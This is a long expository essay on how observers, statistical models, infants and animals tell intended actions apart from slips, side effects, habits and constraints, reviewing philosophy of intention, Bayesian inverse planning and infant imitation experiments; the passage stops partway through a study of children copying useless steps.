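# Telling what a person intended apart from what they merely happened to do

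## Intentions, and the other causes of what people do

People learn about one another largely by watching, and much of what they learn concerns intentions, meaning what someone is trying to bring about and how they plan to do it. Psychologists study how children and adults infer intentions, while economists and computer scientists build statistical models that infer them from records of choices. All of them face the same difficulty, which is that behaviour has other causes besides intention. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns and begins to run the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have just finished an errand that the onlooker missed, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next one. She may also be moving erratically towards the place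 she was heading for all along.

Watching a movement more closely may not show whether the person intended it. As Phillips, Wellman and Spelke (2002) point out in *Infants’ ability to connect gaze and emotional expression to intentional action*, an intended movement and an unintended one can look identical. A person can also intend something and never do it.

### Ends, means and side effects

According to Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, an action is intentional if one can ask the person "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. "Why?" can also call for evidence or a cause, and Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, separates these senses with everyday cases. "The sign said so" gives evidence that there are french fries in the cafeteria today, "a fuse blew" gives the cause of the lights going out, and "he needed more coffee" gives a man's reason for leaving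 a lecture. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also gives a cause, not a reason for acting. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, but someone who replies "for no particular reason" accepts it, so idle doodling still counts as intentional.

One action can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Anscombe's example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house's supply. He is moving his arm, pumping, replenishing the supply and poisoning the inhabitants, and each description gives the reason for the one before it. If the handle also squeaks and he has not noticed, he is making a noise too, but not intentionally, and he has no reason to offer for it.

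Speaks's objection to the test is that self-deceived people act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why, and Speaks sees no way around it. A sincere answer to "Why?" can therefore be wrong, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn people's intentions by asking.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, began with intentions about the future. People settle in advance on what they will do, and their intentions are typically parts of the resulting plans. Intentions must therefore be consistent with one another in a way that desires need not be. Someone can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but intending both would be irrational because nobody could carry out the combined plan. An intention also leads a person to look for ways to fulfil it, which gives an observer some evidence of what the person intends.

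Suppose a runner intends to run a marathon. Running it is the end, and getting to the track by nine is a means. The runner therefore thinks about how to get there, and will presumably look for a taxi if the bus doesn't come. The runner also expects the race to wear down their sneakers, but does no planning to make sure that it does. Their plan would still succeed if the sneakers showed no wear. The wear is a foreseen side effect: something a person expects to cause that is neither their end nor a means to it.

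Bratman adds that if the sneakers are a family heirloom and the runner notices the damage while running, we would probably say that the runner wore them down intentionally, even though this was never part of the plan. "Intentional" then covers more than "intended". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reaches the same conclusion about a variant of the pump case, in which a man hired to pump water keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally without intending to. Anscombe's definition suggests that the poisoning is not intentional, since "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job" is not the kind of answer her definition requires.

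Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he does not care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can make. The program goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of those who read this version, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The second version replaced "harm" with "help", and 77% of its readers said that he did not help the environment intentionally, which Knobe later restated as 23% saying that he did. Another 42 people read a story in which a lieutenant cares only about taking a hill, and his order moves soldiers into the line of fire in one version and out of it in the other.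 The results were similar, with 77% saying the harm was intentional and 70% saying the rescue was not.

The chairman has the same aim and the same indifference in both versions, but participants blamed him more for the harm than they praised him for the benefit. Across the two experiments, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. The more blame or praise participants gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggests that this difference may explain why people call the harm intentional more often than the benefit, though a correlation alone cannot show which judgement comes first.

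The chairman result has held up in at least one much larger test. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated it with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany; 90.5% called the harm intentional and 92.5% said the help was not. But Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, found no such effect among 416 Iranian students who read sixteen different scenarios. Eight harm stories and eight help stories had 26 readers each, so there were 208 readers for each type, which should be enough to detect a gap of sixty points. The evidence is limited, but the effect may well depend on the story, the language or the country.

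Either way, people's judgments about what was intentional are liable to reflect blame as well. Bratman's narrower notion, which counts ends and means as intended but not side effects, is safer for learning what a person was after. Under this notion, the chairman intended neither the harm nor the help. A successor who wanted to carry on his work would pursue the profit, and would lose nothing by switching to a cleaner program that was equally profitable.

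### Patterns that nobody meant

People do many things unintentionally besides causing side effects, and some of these happen regularly enough to look intentional.

- A slip is an action that departs from the person's own plan. A man laying the table drops a cup.
- An outside constraint takes away the option that the person would have chosen: a commuter rides the bus all week because the railway is shut.
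- A habit is a response that a familiar setting triggers, and it can outlast any wish for its result. A driver who has changed jobs still turns off at the old exit.
- False beliefs send people to the wrong place for good reasons, as when a shopper walks to a bakery that closed last month.
- With limited foresight, a chess player takes a pawn and loses the queen three moves later.
- Temptation: a smoker concludes that she ought to quit and lights another cigarette.
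- Coincidence in the surroundings. A cook always has the radio on while baking, and the radio does nothing for the bread.

Temptation is the hardest of these causes to separate from intention. A smoker who gives in to temptation intends to light the cigarette and could say why, but she also judges that she ought not to. An observer who has to name "her goal" must decide whether to count the intention or the judgement.

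An observer also faces a circular problem, because they have to know the goal to recognise mistakes and have to discount mistakes to find the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a person who intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn. The turn is wrong only because of where the walker meant to go, and someone going somewhere else could be right to take it.

### Working backwards from actions

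Statistical models handle the circle by describing each step from wanting to doing, using three terms. A reward function is a numerical description of how much a person values each state or action. In chess it can be as simple as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A policy is a rule for which action the person takes in each state, often given as probabilities, such as turning left at a particular junction nine times in ten. The planner is whatever turns the person's goals into actions, including their biases and limits. A beginner and a grandmaster share the reward function for chess but have different planners and therefore different policies, and an observer sees only their moves.

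To get from the moves back to the goal, the observer assumes some kind of planner and asks which goals would have led it to act this way. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning. It rests on Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given". P(goal) is how probable the observer thought the goal was before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is how probable these actions would be if the person had that goal, which the observer calculates using the assumed planner. P(goal | actions) is how probable the goal is once the observer has seen the actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the product on the right for every candidate goal, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

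Baker and colleagues compared this calculation with people's judgements. Sixteen participants watched animated "aliens" move through simple mazes with three marked goals, and rated at various pauses which goal the alien was pursuing. In some mazes, the alien had to go round a wall to reach either goal A or goal B, and while it did so, participants thought the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap in it and the alien still went round, participants rated B less likely early on, since an alien bound for B would have gone through the gap. Participants interpreted the same steps differently depending on what else the alien could have done, and the Bayesian models reproduced this shift.

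For P(actions | goal) these models need a planner that sometimes errs, or a single odd step would rule out the right goal for good. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely. For a single choice it reads:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here s is the state the person is in and a is an action open to them. Q(s, a) is the value of that action, meaning its immediate reward plus the rewards the person can expect to follow. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. Σ_b adds up the same expression for every available action b, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the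 better one gets 73% of the choices at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. Mistakes that lose more value are rarer. At β = 1, the worse action gets 27% of the choices if its value is lower by 1, but only about 5% if it is lower by 3.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists arrive at the same formula by assuming that people always pick the best option but see things the observer does not, so their choices only look random from outside. A diner who seems to order fish on a whim may always order it when it looks fresh enough.

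The formula can also explain too much. If the observer assumes the running woman has one fixed destination, only a low β can account for her about-turn. Baker and colleagues note that a low β fits most paths moderately well but none closely. In their maze experiment, a model that allowed goals to change along the way came closer to people's judgements.

### The clerk and the pigeonholes

In this example, the observer's conclusion depends heavily on the kind of error he assumes. A clerk is sorting a batch of letters that all belong in the same pigeonhole, either the left-hand or the right-hand one. The observer thinks it 80% likely that the clerk means the left-hand hole, and knows that the clerk slips 10% of the time, putting a letter in the hole he did not mean. (In the Boltzmann formula, this slip rate means that β times the difference in value is about 2.2.) The clerk puts one letter in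 the right-hand hole.

If the clerk meant left, this was a slip, and the product is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If he meant right, the product is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance that he meant left is 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%. If a second letter also goes into the right-hand hole, and slips are independent (one doesn't change the chance of another), the products become 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162. The chance that he meant left then falls to about 5%.

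Suppose instead that the clerk never slips, but there is a 10% chance that he has the two labels swapped in his head. The first letter gives the same 31%. Later letters add nothing, because a clerk with swapped labels puts every letter in the wrong hole, so two hundred misplaced letters are as likely as one. The last column below allows for both kinds of error, each at 10%.

| Letters in the right hole | Chance he meant left: independent slips | Chance he meant left: swapped labels | Chance he meant left: either or both |
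|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 47% |
| 2 | 5% | 31% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 31% | 31% |

Repetition removes random errors such as slips, which vary independently from one occasion to the next. It doesn't remove a systematic error such as the swapped labels, which repeats because its cause persists. The figure in the last column therefore stops falling at 31%, once repetition has removed the doubt that slips had added.

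Most of the causes listed earlier persist. The railway stays shut, the driver keeps turning off at the old exit, and the chess player will overlook the same kind of trap next week. Boltzmann rationality doesn't account for this persistence, because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who takes route A to work four days in a row although route B is better. An observer who uses the standard formula and takes the reward function as known still expects route B on the fifth day with high confidence. The error is worse if the observer can also revise their estimate of the goal. For example, an observer who mistakes the effects of the clerk's swapped labels for independent slips will be 99.5% sure by the third letter that the clerk meant the right hole, though the evidence supports only 69%.

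Laidlaw and Dragan address this by applying the exponential rule to whole policies instead of separate choices. The observer starts with a range of policies the person might have, giving more weight to better ones, and narrows it down as the person acts. After the commuter has taken route A for four days, "takes route A" is the likely policy. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, this method predicted real players far more accurately than ordinary Boltzmann rationality, and about as well as a model trained on much more data to imitate people. But the goal of the game was known from the start. When the observer is trying to infer the goal, knowing that the commuter will take route A again doesn't show whether he likes it or is mistaken about its length, since different goals can fit the same choices.

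Watching the clerk sort more letters will not help, but other kinds of evidence might. Phillips and colleagues point out that people tend to look at what they are reaching for, and may show pleasure when they get it or surprise when the result is unexpected. Those signs should help an observer spot slips, since a clerk who sees a letter land in the wrong hole may wince and take it back. They do not help with the swapped labels, because that clerk is satisfied every time. The observer would have to ask him what he thinks the labels say, or read them out to him and watch where he puts the next letter.

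## Infants who see an adult fail or slip

A toddler of eighteen months can't explain what she has understood about an adult's intentions, so psychologists show her an action and watch what she does next. Slips and failed attempts are better for this than successful actions, because the intended result never occurs. When a child copies a successful action, she may have noticed only its result, so her copying reveals little about whether she understood the intention.

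### The dumbbell that stayed in one piece

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, used five toys built in his laboratory so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell made of two wooden cubes, each with a plastic tube, with one tube fitting tightly inside the other. An adult held the cubes and pulled outwards, but one of his hands slipped off the end. He did this three times in about twenty seconds without pulling the dumbbell apart, then placed it in front of the child for twenty seconds. With the other toys, he aimed a stick at a button and missed, dropped a loop beside the prong it should have hung on, let a string of beads fall outside a cylinder, and failed to fit a square with a hole in it over a peg. He never mentioned the task, and neither his face nor his voice showed that anything had gone wrong.

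Ten children saw these failures. Another ten saw the adult succeed, and ten more got the toys with no demonstration. The last ten watched him handle each toy for just as long, for example by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards, without attempting anything. Meltzoff included this group because toddlers may play more with something an adult has just picked up.

Each group of ten children was given five toys, and so had fifty chances to complete an act. Children who had seen only failures did so 40 times, and those who had seen the adult succeed did so 38 times. Children who had seen no demonstration did so 12 times, and those who had seen the adult handle the toys idly did so 10 times. The children who had seen failures were also quick, completing the act about five seconds after first touching the toy, compared with four for those who had seen it done.

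The children who saw the adult drop the loop beside the prong put it on the prong instead. They could presumably have copied the miss, since nine of the ten children who watched the adult's idle handling reproduced at least one of those pointless movements.

In a second experiment, 30 children watched a woman's hand slip off the dumbbell and 30 watched mechanical pincers make the same movement. In the first group, 18 children then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with only 3 in the second. Both displays held the children's attention almost completely, and neither seemed to frighten them. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers see goals in what people do but see a machine's movements only as motion.

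The sixfold difference probably overstates what the children learned from the woman's effort. In the first experiment, 6 of the 20 children in the two control groups pulled the dumbbell apart without having seen anyone try. The machine group did so less often, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the pincers made pulling less attractive. Children who had seen the woman try were about twice as likely to pull the dumbbell apart as the control children.

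Meltzoff also left open whether the children thought of the adult as having something in mind or just saw that the action had a goal. Either understanding would be enough for learning what someone was trying to do.

Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, got the same result with 18-month-olds, but 12-month-olds seldom completed an act they had seen fail. In other imitation experiments, infants began to complete failed acts at around 15 months. Younger infants may understand more than they can show by imitating. In studies that measure how long infants look at a scene, 10- and 12-month-olds treat a reach as aimed at something even when it fails, whereas 8-month-olds do so only when it succeeds.

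### Perhaps the toys gave it away

Seeing that a loop might go on a prong takes no insight into other people. Psychologists call the uses that an object's shape makes available its affordances. Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”* (2002), suggested that the failed attempts had merely drawn children's attention to these affordances. An adult who nearly gets the beads into the cylinder brings the two together, whereas the idle handling in Meltzoff's control group did not.

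They tested this in London with copies of the five toys and two new kinds of demonstration. In one, the infant saw each toy before and after the adult used it, but a cardboard screen hid the adult's actions. With the button, the infant only heard the buzzer. In the other, the adult held the loop still about a centimetre from the prong for ten seconds, then put it down. The adult did the equivalent with the other toys. Each group had ten infants. The table gives the share of toys with which the infants completed the act at any point in the twenty seconds, and the share with which they did so as their first action.

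| What the infants saw | 19-month-olds: at any point | 19-month-olds: first action | 17-month-olds: at any point | 17-month-olds: first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful act | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Before and after only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% | 28% |
| Idle handling | 25% | 12% | – | – |

Infants who had seen failed attempts did not do statistically significantly better than infants who had seen either of the new demonstrations. Huang and colleagues gave most weight to the infants' first actions. These were often something other than what the adult intended, which is hard to explain if the infants had worked out that intention. They may have been exploring the toys and finding out for themselves what fitted where.

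Meltzoff had already partly answered this in his 1995 paper. He argued that children were unlikely to have succeeded by accident while copying the adult's movements, since missing the peg is easier than getting the square over it. Sometimes a child's own hands slipped off the dumbbell, exactly reproducing the adult's movement, and the child at once pulled harder. This is fairly good evidence against accidental success, but weaker evidence against Huang and colleagues' explanation, because a child who had noticed for herself that the dumbbell might come apart would pull harder too. The result with the pincers is harder for them to explain, since the same slipping movement on the same toy should have suggested the same act.

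Their experiments also have weaknesses. The screen left the finished result in view, whereas infants who watched the failed attempts never saw it. An infant who hangs up the loop because she has seen it hanging there would get the same score as one who does so because she has seen someone trying to hang it. The demonstration with the parts held close together is harder to dismiss, but somebody holding a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds looks rather like somebody about to hang it up. Huang and colleagues recognised part of this problem and showed each pose only once, so that it would not look like a series of attempts. With ten infants to a group, an experiment can also easily miss a real difference.

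The London infants also behaved somewhat differently from the earlier ones. After seeing failed attempts, Meltzoff's children completed 80% of the acts and Bellagamba and Tomasello's 18-month-olds 72%, compared with 54% and 44% in London, although all the groups did about equally well after a successful demonstration. Huang and colleagues think their stricter scoring, which put near misses in a separate category, may explain the lower rates. Scoring seems less likely to explain why their infants copied the idle handling in only about 10% of trials, counting their first two actions, when Meltzoff's had copied it in about half, so something else about the procedure or the children probably differed.

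Even so, children in both London and Meltzoff's laboratory completed the act more often after seeing an adult try and fail than after seeing an adult handle the toy idly. This evidence does not show whether the children had learned about the adult's aim or about the toy.

The small groups are also a reason for caution, because other well-known findings about young children's social understanding have been hard to replicate. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original films from a famous study of false belief. Only about half of the children looked ahead to where the person was about to act, so the films could not be used to tell whether they were taking her beliefs into account. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* found that 16 of 32 infants reached for a helpful character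 over a hindering one, compared with 26 of 28 in the original study, though the infants in the newer study were older and watched animations instead of puppets. Neither result bears directly on failed attempts, but both original findings had looked at least as secure as the findings about failed attempts.

### "There!" and "Woops!"

With a slip, unlike a failed attempt, the child sees a completed act and has to work out that the adult did not mean it. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, showed twenty infants two-step series of actions on objects, each ending in an interesting result. The adult said "There!" after some actions, as if she had meant them, and "Woops!" after others, as if they were accidents. The infants then had a chance to produce the result themselves. They copied almost twice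 as many of the intended actions as of the accidental ones.

Affordances explain this less easily. The infants saw both the intended and the accidental actions carried out in full, and the interesting result followed both, so an infant who only wanted to produce that result had no obvious reason to leave out the accidental ones.

The weakness in this evidence is that infants could be responding to the words alone. By fourteen months an infant has probably often heard "Woops!" when food is spilt, and may have learned not to repeat what comes before it. She could then avoid copying slips without understanding what the adult was trying to do. Even so, she would be using the word much as an adult observer would, as a sign of which actions to discount.

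### Unwilling or unable

In other experiments, the infant has nothing to copy. In *Unwilling versus unable* (2005), Behne, Carpenter and colleagues had a woman hand infants one toy after another, but now and then she didn't hand one over. Sometimes she was unwilling, and teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself. At other times she was unable, for instance because she dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling, reaching for the toy or looking away more. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two apart.

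The infant ends up without a toy in both cases, so her reaction can't depend on the result alone, as it might when she copies a successful act. The test also doesn't require manual skill, so it works with animals and with infants too young to handle Meltzoff's toys.

Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, ran the test on twelve zoo chimpanzees, with a human passing them food through a panel. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, explains how he and the other experimenters matched the movements. To tease, the human held the food out and drew it back. In one matched version he dropped the food and it rolled back to him, and in another he tried to push it through a hole that was too small. The food's path and the human's gaze were much the same in each version, but the clumsy and blocked attempts looked quite different from each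 other. If a chimpanzee was patient with both of these and impatient with the teasing, it would be hard to explain the difference by any single feature of the movement.

Tomasello reports that the chimpanzees responded this way. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unwilling or unable* that the detailed results are less consistent. The chimpanzees begged and protested more at the teaser than at the blocked human, but not significantly more than at the clumsy one. They walked away from the teaser sooner than from the clumsy human, but not sooner than from the blocked one.

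Völter and colleagues tried to fix flaws in an earlier study in which 51 dogs had also seemed to tell the difference. In that study, the human said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when dropping the food, and the dogs could walk round the barrier to where the food had fallen. The new experiments closed off the barrier, and the experimenter stayed silent with a neutral face. She offered sausage through a hole in a transparent panel for thirty seconds at a time, and either snatched it back, dropped it down a ramp on her own side, or pushed it against a hole she had covered. Software tracked each dog's body in three dimensions from eight cameras, so the result did not depend only on people's judgement of the videos.

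Across two samples totaling 96 pet dogs, the dogs were more impatient with the experimenter who teased them, as the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan. It makes sense to wait for someone who is willing but clumsy, since she may succeed next time. Afterwards, though, the dogs showed no preference for one experimenter over another. In an older experiment that Tomasello describes, chimpanzees also showed no preference between a person who had spilled their juice by accident and one who had poured it on the floor on purpose.

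Matching the movements rules out some explanations but not all, because snatching food back still looks different from dropping it. A dog may have learned that a hand that jerks away seldom gives anything. Capuchin monkeys, horses, Tonkean macaques and three African grey parrots have also reacted differently to a teaser in similar tests. These results may mean that many animals understand human intentions, or that animals can pass the test without understanding them.

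### Cues to what the adult meant

The plainest cue is an exclamation such as "Woops!", which can mark any action as a mistake, even one that turned out well. But the listener has to know the word, and the speaker has to notice the slip. Children and apes can sometimes tell an accident from a deliberate act without it. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, a later study of Tonkean macaques, describes an experiment in which a person deliberately placed a marker on one box and accidentally dropped it on another. When looking for a reward, two- and three-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans all chose the deliberately marked box more often, though a similar test with chimpanzees found no such preference.

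Repeated effort was the main cue in Meltzoff's demonstrations, but the variation in where the adult missed probably mattered too. The adult brought the stick down to the left of the button, then to the right, then above it. All three misses make sense if the adult was aiming at the button. If the stick had landed on the same spot every time, a child would have had good reason to think the adult meant to tap there.

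Correction is not a fully reliable sign of intention, because a second try does not by itself show that the first one failed. The clumsy experimenter picked up the sausage and held it out again, but so did the teaser after pulling it away. The point at which a person stops may be more useful. The toddlers whose hands slipped off the dumbbell kept pulling until it came apart, so anyone watching could have told that they meant to pull it apart.

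A wince or a look of surprise would presumably also help, but the toddlers and dogs didn't need one. Meltzoff's adult showed no disappointment when he failed, and the woman with the sausage wore a face mask throughout.

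## Children who copy odd and useless steps

When a child watches an adult switch on a lamp, she can see what the adult wanted but may not understand the method. The adult may have a good reason for doing it in an odd way, or may have had no alternative. Some steps may do nothing. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* mentions habit, error and inexperience as causes of inefficient demonstrations. A child who copies every step will pick up these faults, while one who aims only for the same result may leave out a step whose purpose she can't see.

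### A lamp lit with the forehead

In 1988, Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who lit up a box by leaning forward and touching it with his forehead. A week later, 8 of the 12 infants touched the box with their own heads. None of the infants who hadn't seen the adult do it touched the box this way. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, found this surprising, because infants could have used their hands much more easily. They suspected the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free.

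To test this, they had a woman say she was cold and ask for a blanket. In front of 13 infants she let it hang from her shoulders, leaving her hands free, and in front of another 14 she held it closed with both hands. She then lit a lamp with her forehead three times. When the infants returned a week later, 69% of the first group used their heads, compared with 21% of the second. (The researchers published these figures in 2002. Their 2001 paper gives 75% and 27%, but it also reports that 11 of the 14 infants in the second group didn't copy her, which fits 21%.) Forgetting doesn't explain the difference. Six of those 11 infants pointed at the woman, often smiling or giggling, so they seem to have remembered what she did.

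Gergely and colleagues call this rational imitation. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. The woman wants the lamp to light up.
2. People pursue a goal by the most efficient means open to them.
3. If her hands are holding a blanket, her head is the best means she has, so the blanket fully explains the odd movement.
4. If her hands are free, she could have pressed the lamp with one of them. Using her head must therefore have some advantage that the infant can't see.
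5. The infant's own hands are free either way, so she will use her head only if she has concluded that it works better.

This is a case of inverse planning, which I'll illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose an infant thinks there is a 10% chance that the lamp works better with a head. An adult with free hands would use her head 90% of the time on such a lamp, but only 2% of the time on an ordinary one. After one head touch, the chance that the lamp works better with a head rises to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 83%. An adult clutching a blanket would use her head 90% of the time on either lamp, so her head touch is no evidence about the lamp and the chance stays at 10%.

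The fifth step fits the infants' behaviour poorly. All of them pressed the lamp by hand at least once, and 9 of the 12 who used their heads had already lit it by hand, so those 9 had no practical need to try anything else. Gergely and colleagues suggest that these infants may have been trying to find out what the advantage of using the head was, or reminding the woman of the funny thing she had done.

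Two of the three researchers later criticised the explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) call it unfalsifiable because it treats both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. That seems a little harsh, since the explanation predicts a difference between the two groups, and an experiment could fail to find one.

A similar difference appeared in an experiment with no lamp or blanket. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006), a woman walked a toy dog up to the door of a house, then made it jump in through the chimney. When the door had been open all along, 13 of 16 infants put the dog down the chimney on their own turn, compared with 7 of 16 when the door had been shut. The difference appeared only in the second of two rounds. The door was open for every infant's turn, but for the infants who had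 seen it shut, the woman had only just opened it, which may have drawn their attention to it.

### Distraction and posture

A woman wrapped in a blanket looks strange, and infants distracted by the blanket may notice less of what she does with her head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation with 58 infants in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*. They first repeated the original comparison and got a similar result, with 71% copying when the woman's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied.

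For another group, the woman held the blanket around her throughout a five-minute warm-up, kicking a ball to the infant because she couldn't use her hands. This gave the infants time to get used to the blanket, and 73% of them copied the head touch. Rational imitation predicts little copying here, since her hands were just as occupied as before. In a final group her hands were free, but she put two red smiley faces on the table. Here, 8 of 15 infants (53%) copied her, compared with 10 of 14 (71%) without the smileys, a difference that could easily be chance.

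The case for distraction therefore rests mainly on the result with the familiar blanket. Beisert and colleagues think that result rules out rational imitation. But during the warm-up, infants also spent several minutes watching a woman play ball without her hands, so they might have taken the head touch as more of the same game and joined in.

Posture is another possible explanation. Infants who lean forward to touch a lamp with their heads usually put their hands on the table for support. The psychologist Markus Paulus and his colleagues argue that infants copy a movement more readily when it matches how they would make it themselves. This would explain why they copy an adult whose hands are on the table more often than one clutching a blanket.

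*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how Paulus's group tested this. Infants copied most when the adult's hands were on the table, even if she was holding a ball in each. They copied less when she held her hands in the air, or when a large button fastened the blanket and her hands hung free underneath.

The result with the balls is hard for rational imitation to explain, because the adult's hands were occupied and the infants copied her anyway. The result with the button is weaker evidence. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, point out that the infants could not see the adult's hands and may not have known what a button does, so they may have thought she was holding the blanket. Posture also doesn't explain the result with the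 familiar blanket, since infants often copied that woman although her hands were nowhere near the table.

Heimann and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves with 63 children aged roughly 13 to 16 months, some in a laboratory and others at home or in day care. Of the children who saw the adult's hands, 46% copied the head touch, as did 46% of those who saw the hands covered by a blanket. These groups were too small to rule out a modest difference, but they would probably have revealed a gap of nearly fifty points like the original one.

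Unlike the earlier experimenters, this adult did not shiver or say that she was cold, so the children had no reason for the blanket and may not have realised that it kept her hands busy. The result could therefore still be consistent with rational imitation. It is harder to reconcile with the other two explanations, because a blanket should be just as distracting, and the adult's posture just as unlike the infant's, whether or not she says she is cold.

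### Showing and merely doing

Király and colleagues propose that infants copy the head touch because they think the woman is teaching them something. She looks at the infant and calls her by name, which the infant takes as a sign that something worth learning will follow. The infant then stops expecting the method to be efficient. Much of what adults teach children looks inefficient, such as eating with cutlery when fingers would be easier.

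An infant who sees the woman clutching the blanket learns that touching the lamp turns it on. If the woman's hands are free, the infant also learns that you're supposed to touch it with your head. The infant then has two things to do, which would explain why so many infants lit the lamp by hand and then used their heads as well.

The researchers tested this with 69 infants. For about half of them, the woman behaved as in the original experiment, and 65% copied her when her hands were free, compared with 24% when they were occupied. The other infants were playing on the floor with a parent when a woman came in, rang a buzzer to attract attention and lit the lamp with her head without looking at them or speaking to them. In this group, whether her hands were free made no significant difference to copying. The infants watched for about as long in both settings. If the blanket distracted infants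 or spoiled the match in posture, it should have reduced copying in both settings.

In the study by Király and colleagues, 28 infants used their heads. Heimann and colleagues count 15 of them among the 34 infants whom the woman had addressed, which leaves 13 of the 35 whom she had ignored, or 37%. Infants almost never touch such a lamp with their heads unprompted, so these results don't support Király and colleagues' conclusion that infants pick up the odd method only when someone is addressing them. The teaching signals seem to have affected whether the infants took the blanket into account more than whether they copied at all.

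In a second experiment, the woman addressed the infants but stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark, and far fewer infants copied her. Teaching signals are therefore not enough if the movement has no visible result. A week later, infants who had seen the lamp light up copied her about as often whether or not she was in the room, so they were probably not copying her just to please her.

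The table gives the share of infants who used their heads in the four comparisons. For Király and colleagues, it includes only the infants whom the woman addressed.

| Experiment | Hands free | Hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Király and colleagues | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
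| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

In the first three experiments, the woman made a show of being cold. That detail alone would not justify a confident conclusion, but the pattern suggests that infants make allowances for an adult's constraints when the constraints are obvious. Heimann and colleagues mention another experiment that fits, in which 12-month-olds copied selectively without any spoken explanation when the adult's hands were tied to the table. The familiar blanket and the balls still count against this view, and distraction or posture may well account for part of the original gap. The idea that infants use their heads because they think it is the most efficient method is less plausible, since most of them had already found a better one.

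### The hole that led nowhere

The head touch was awkward, but it did light the lamp. Older children also copy steps that achieve nothing. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. A human demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of the box and pushed a rod into the hole beneath, where it hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front, put the rod in there and pulled out a reward. Only the steps at the front door were necessary. Viewers could see that the top hole led nowhere only if the box was transparent.

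Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda tried both boxes. Among the six who started with the opaque box, the typical chimpanzee made 59% of its rod insertions in the useless top hole. With the transparent box, the figure fell to 6%. The six who started with the transparent box mostly ignored the top hole, even after they moved to the opaque one. In separate tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that would touch the food over one that would miss it, and avoided food behind a clear barrier. So they probably understood why the top hole was useless.

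Horner and Whiten then tested 16 children aged three and four at two Scottish nurseries, with a sticker as the reward. In a pilot study, other children had said they thought the game was about copying, so in the main experiment the demonstrator left the room while each child had a turn. The children still copied the useless steps with both the transparent box and the opaque one.

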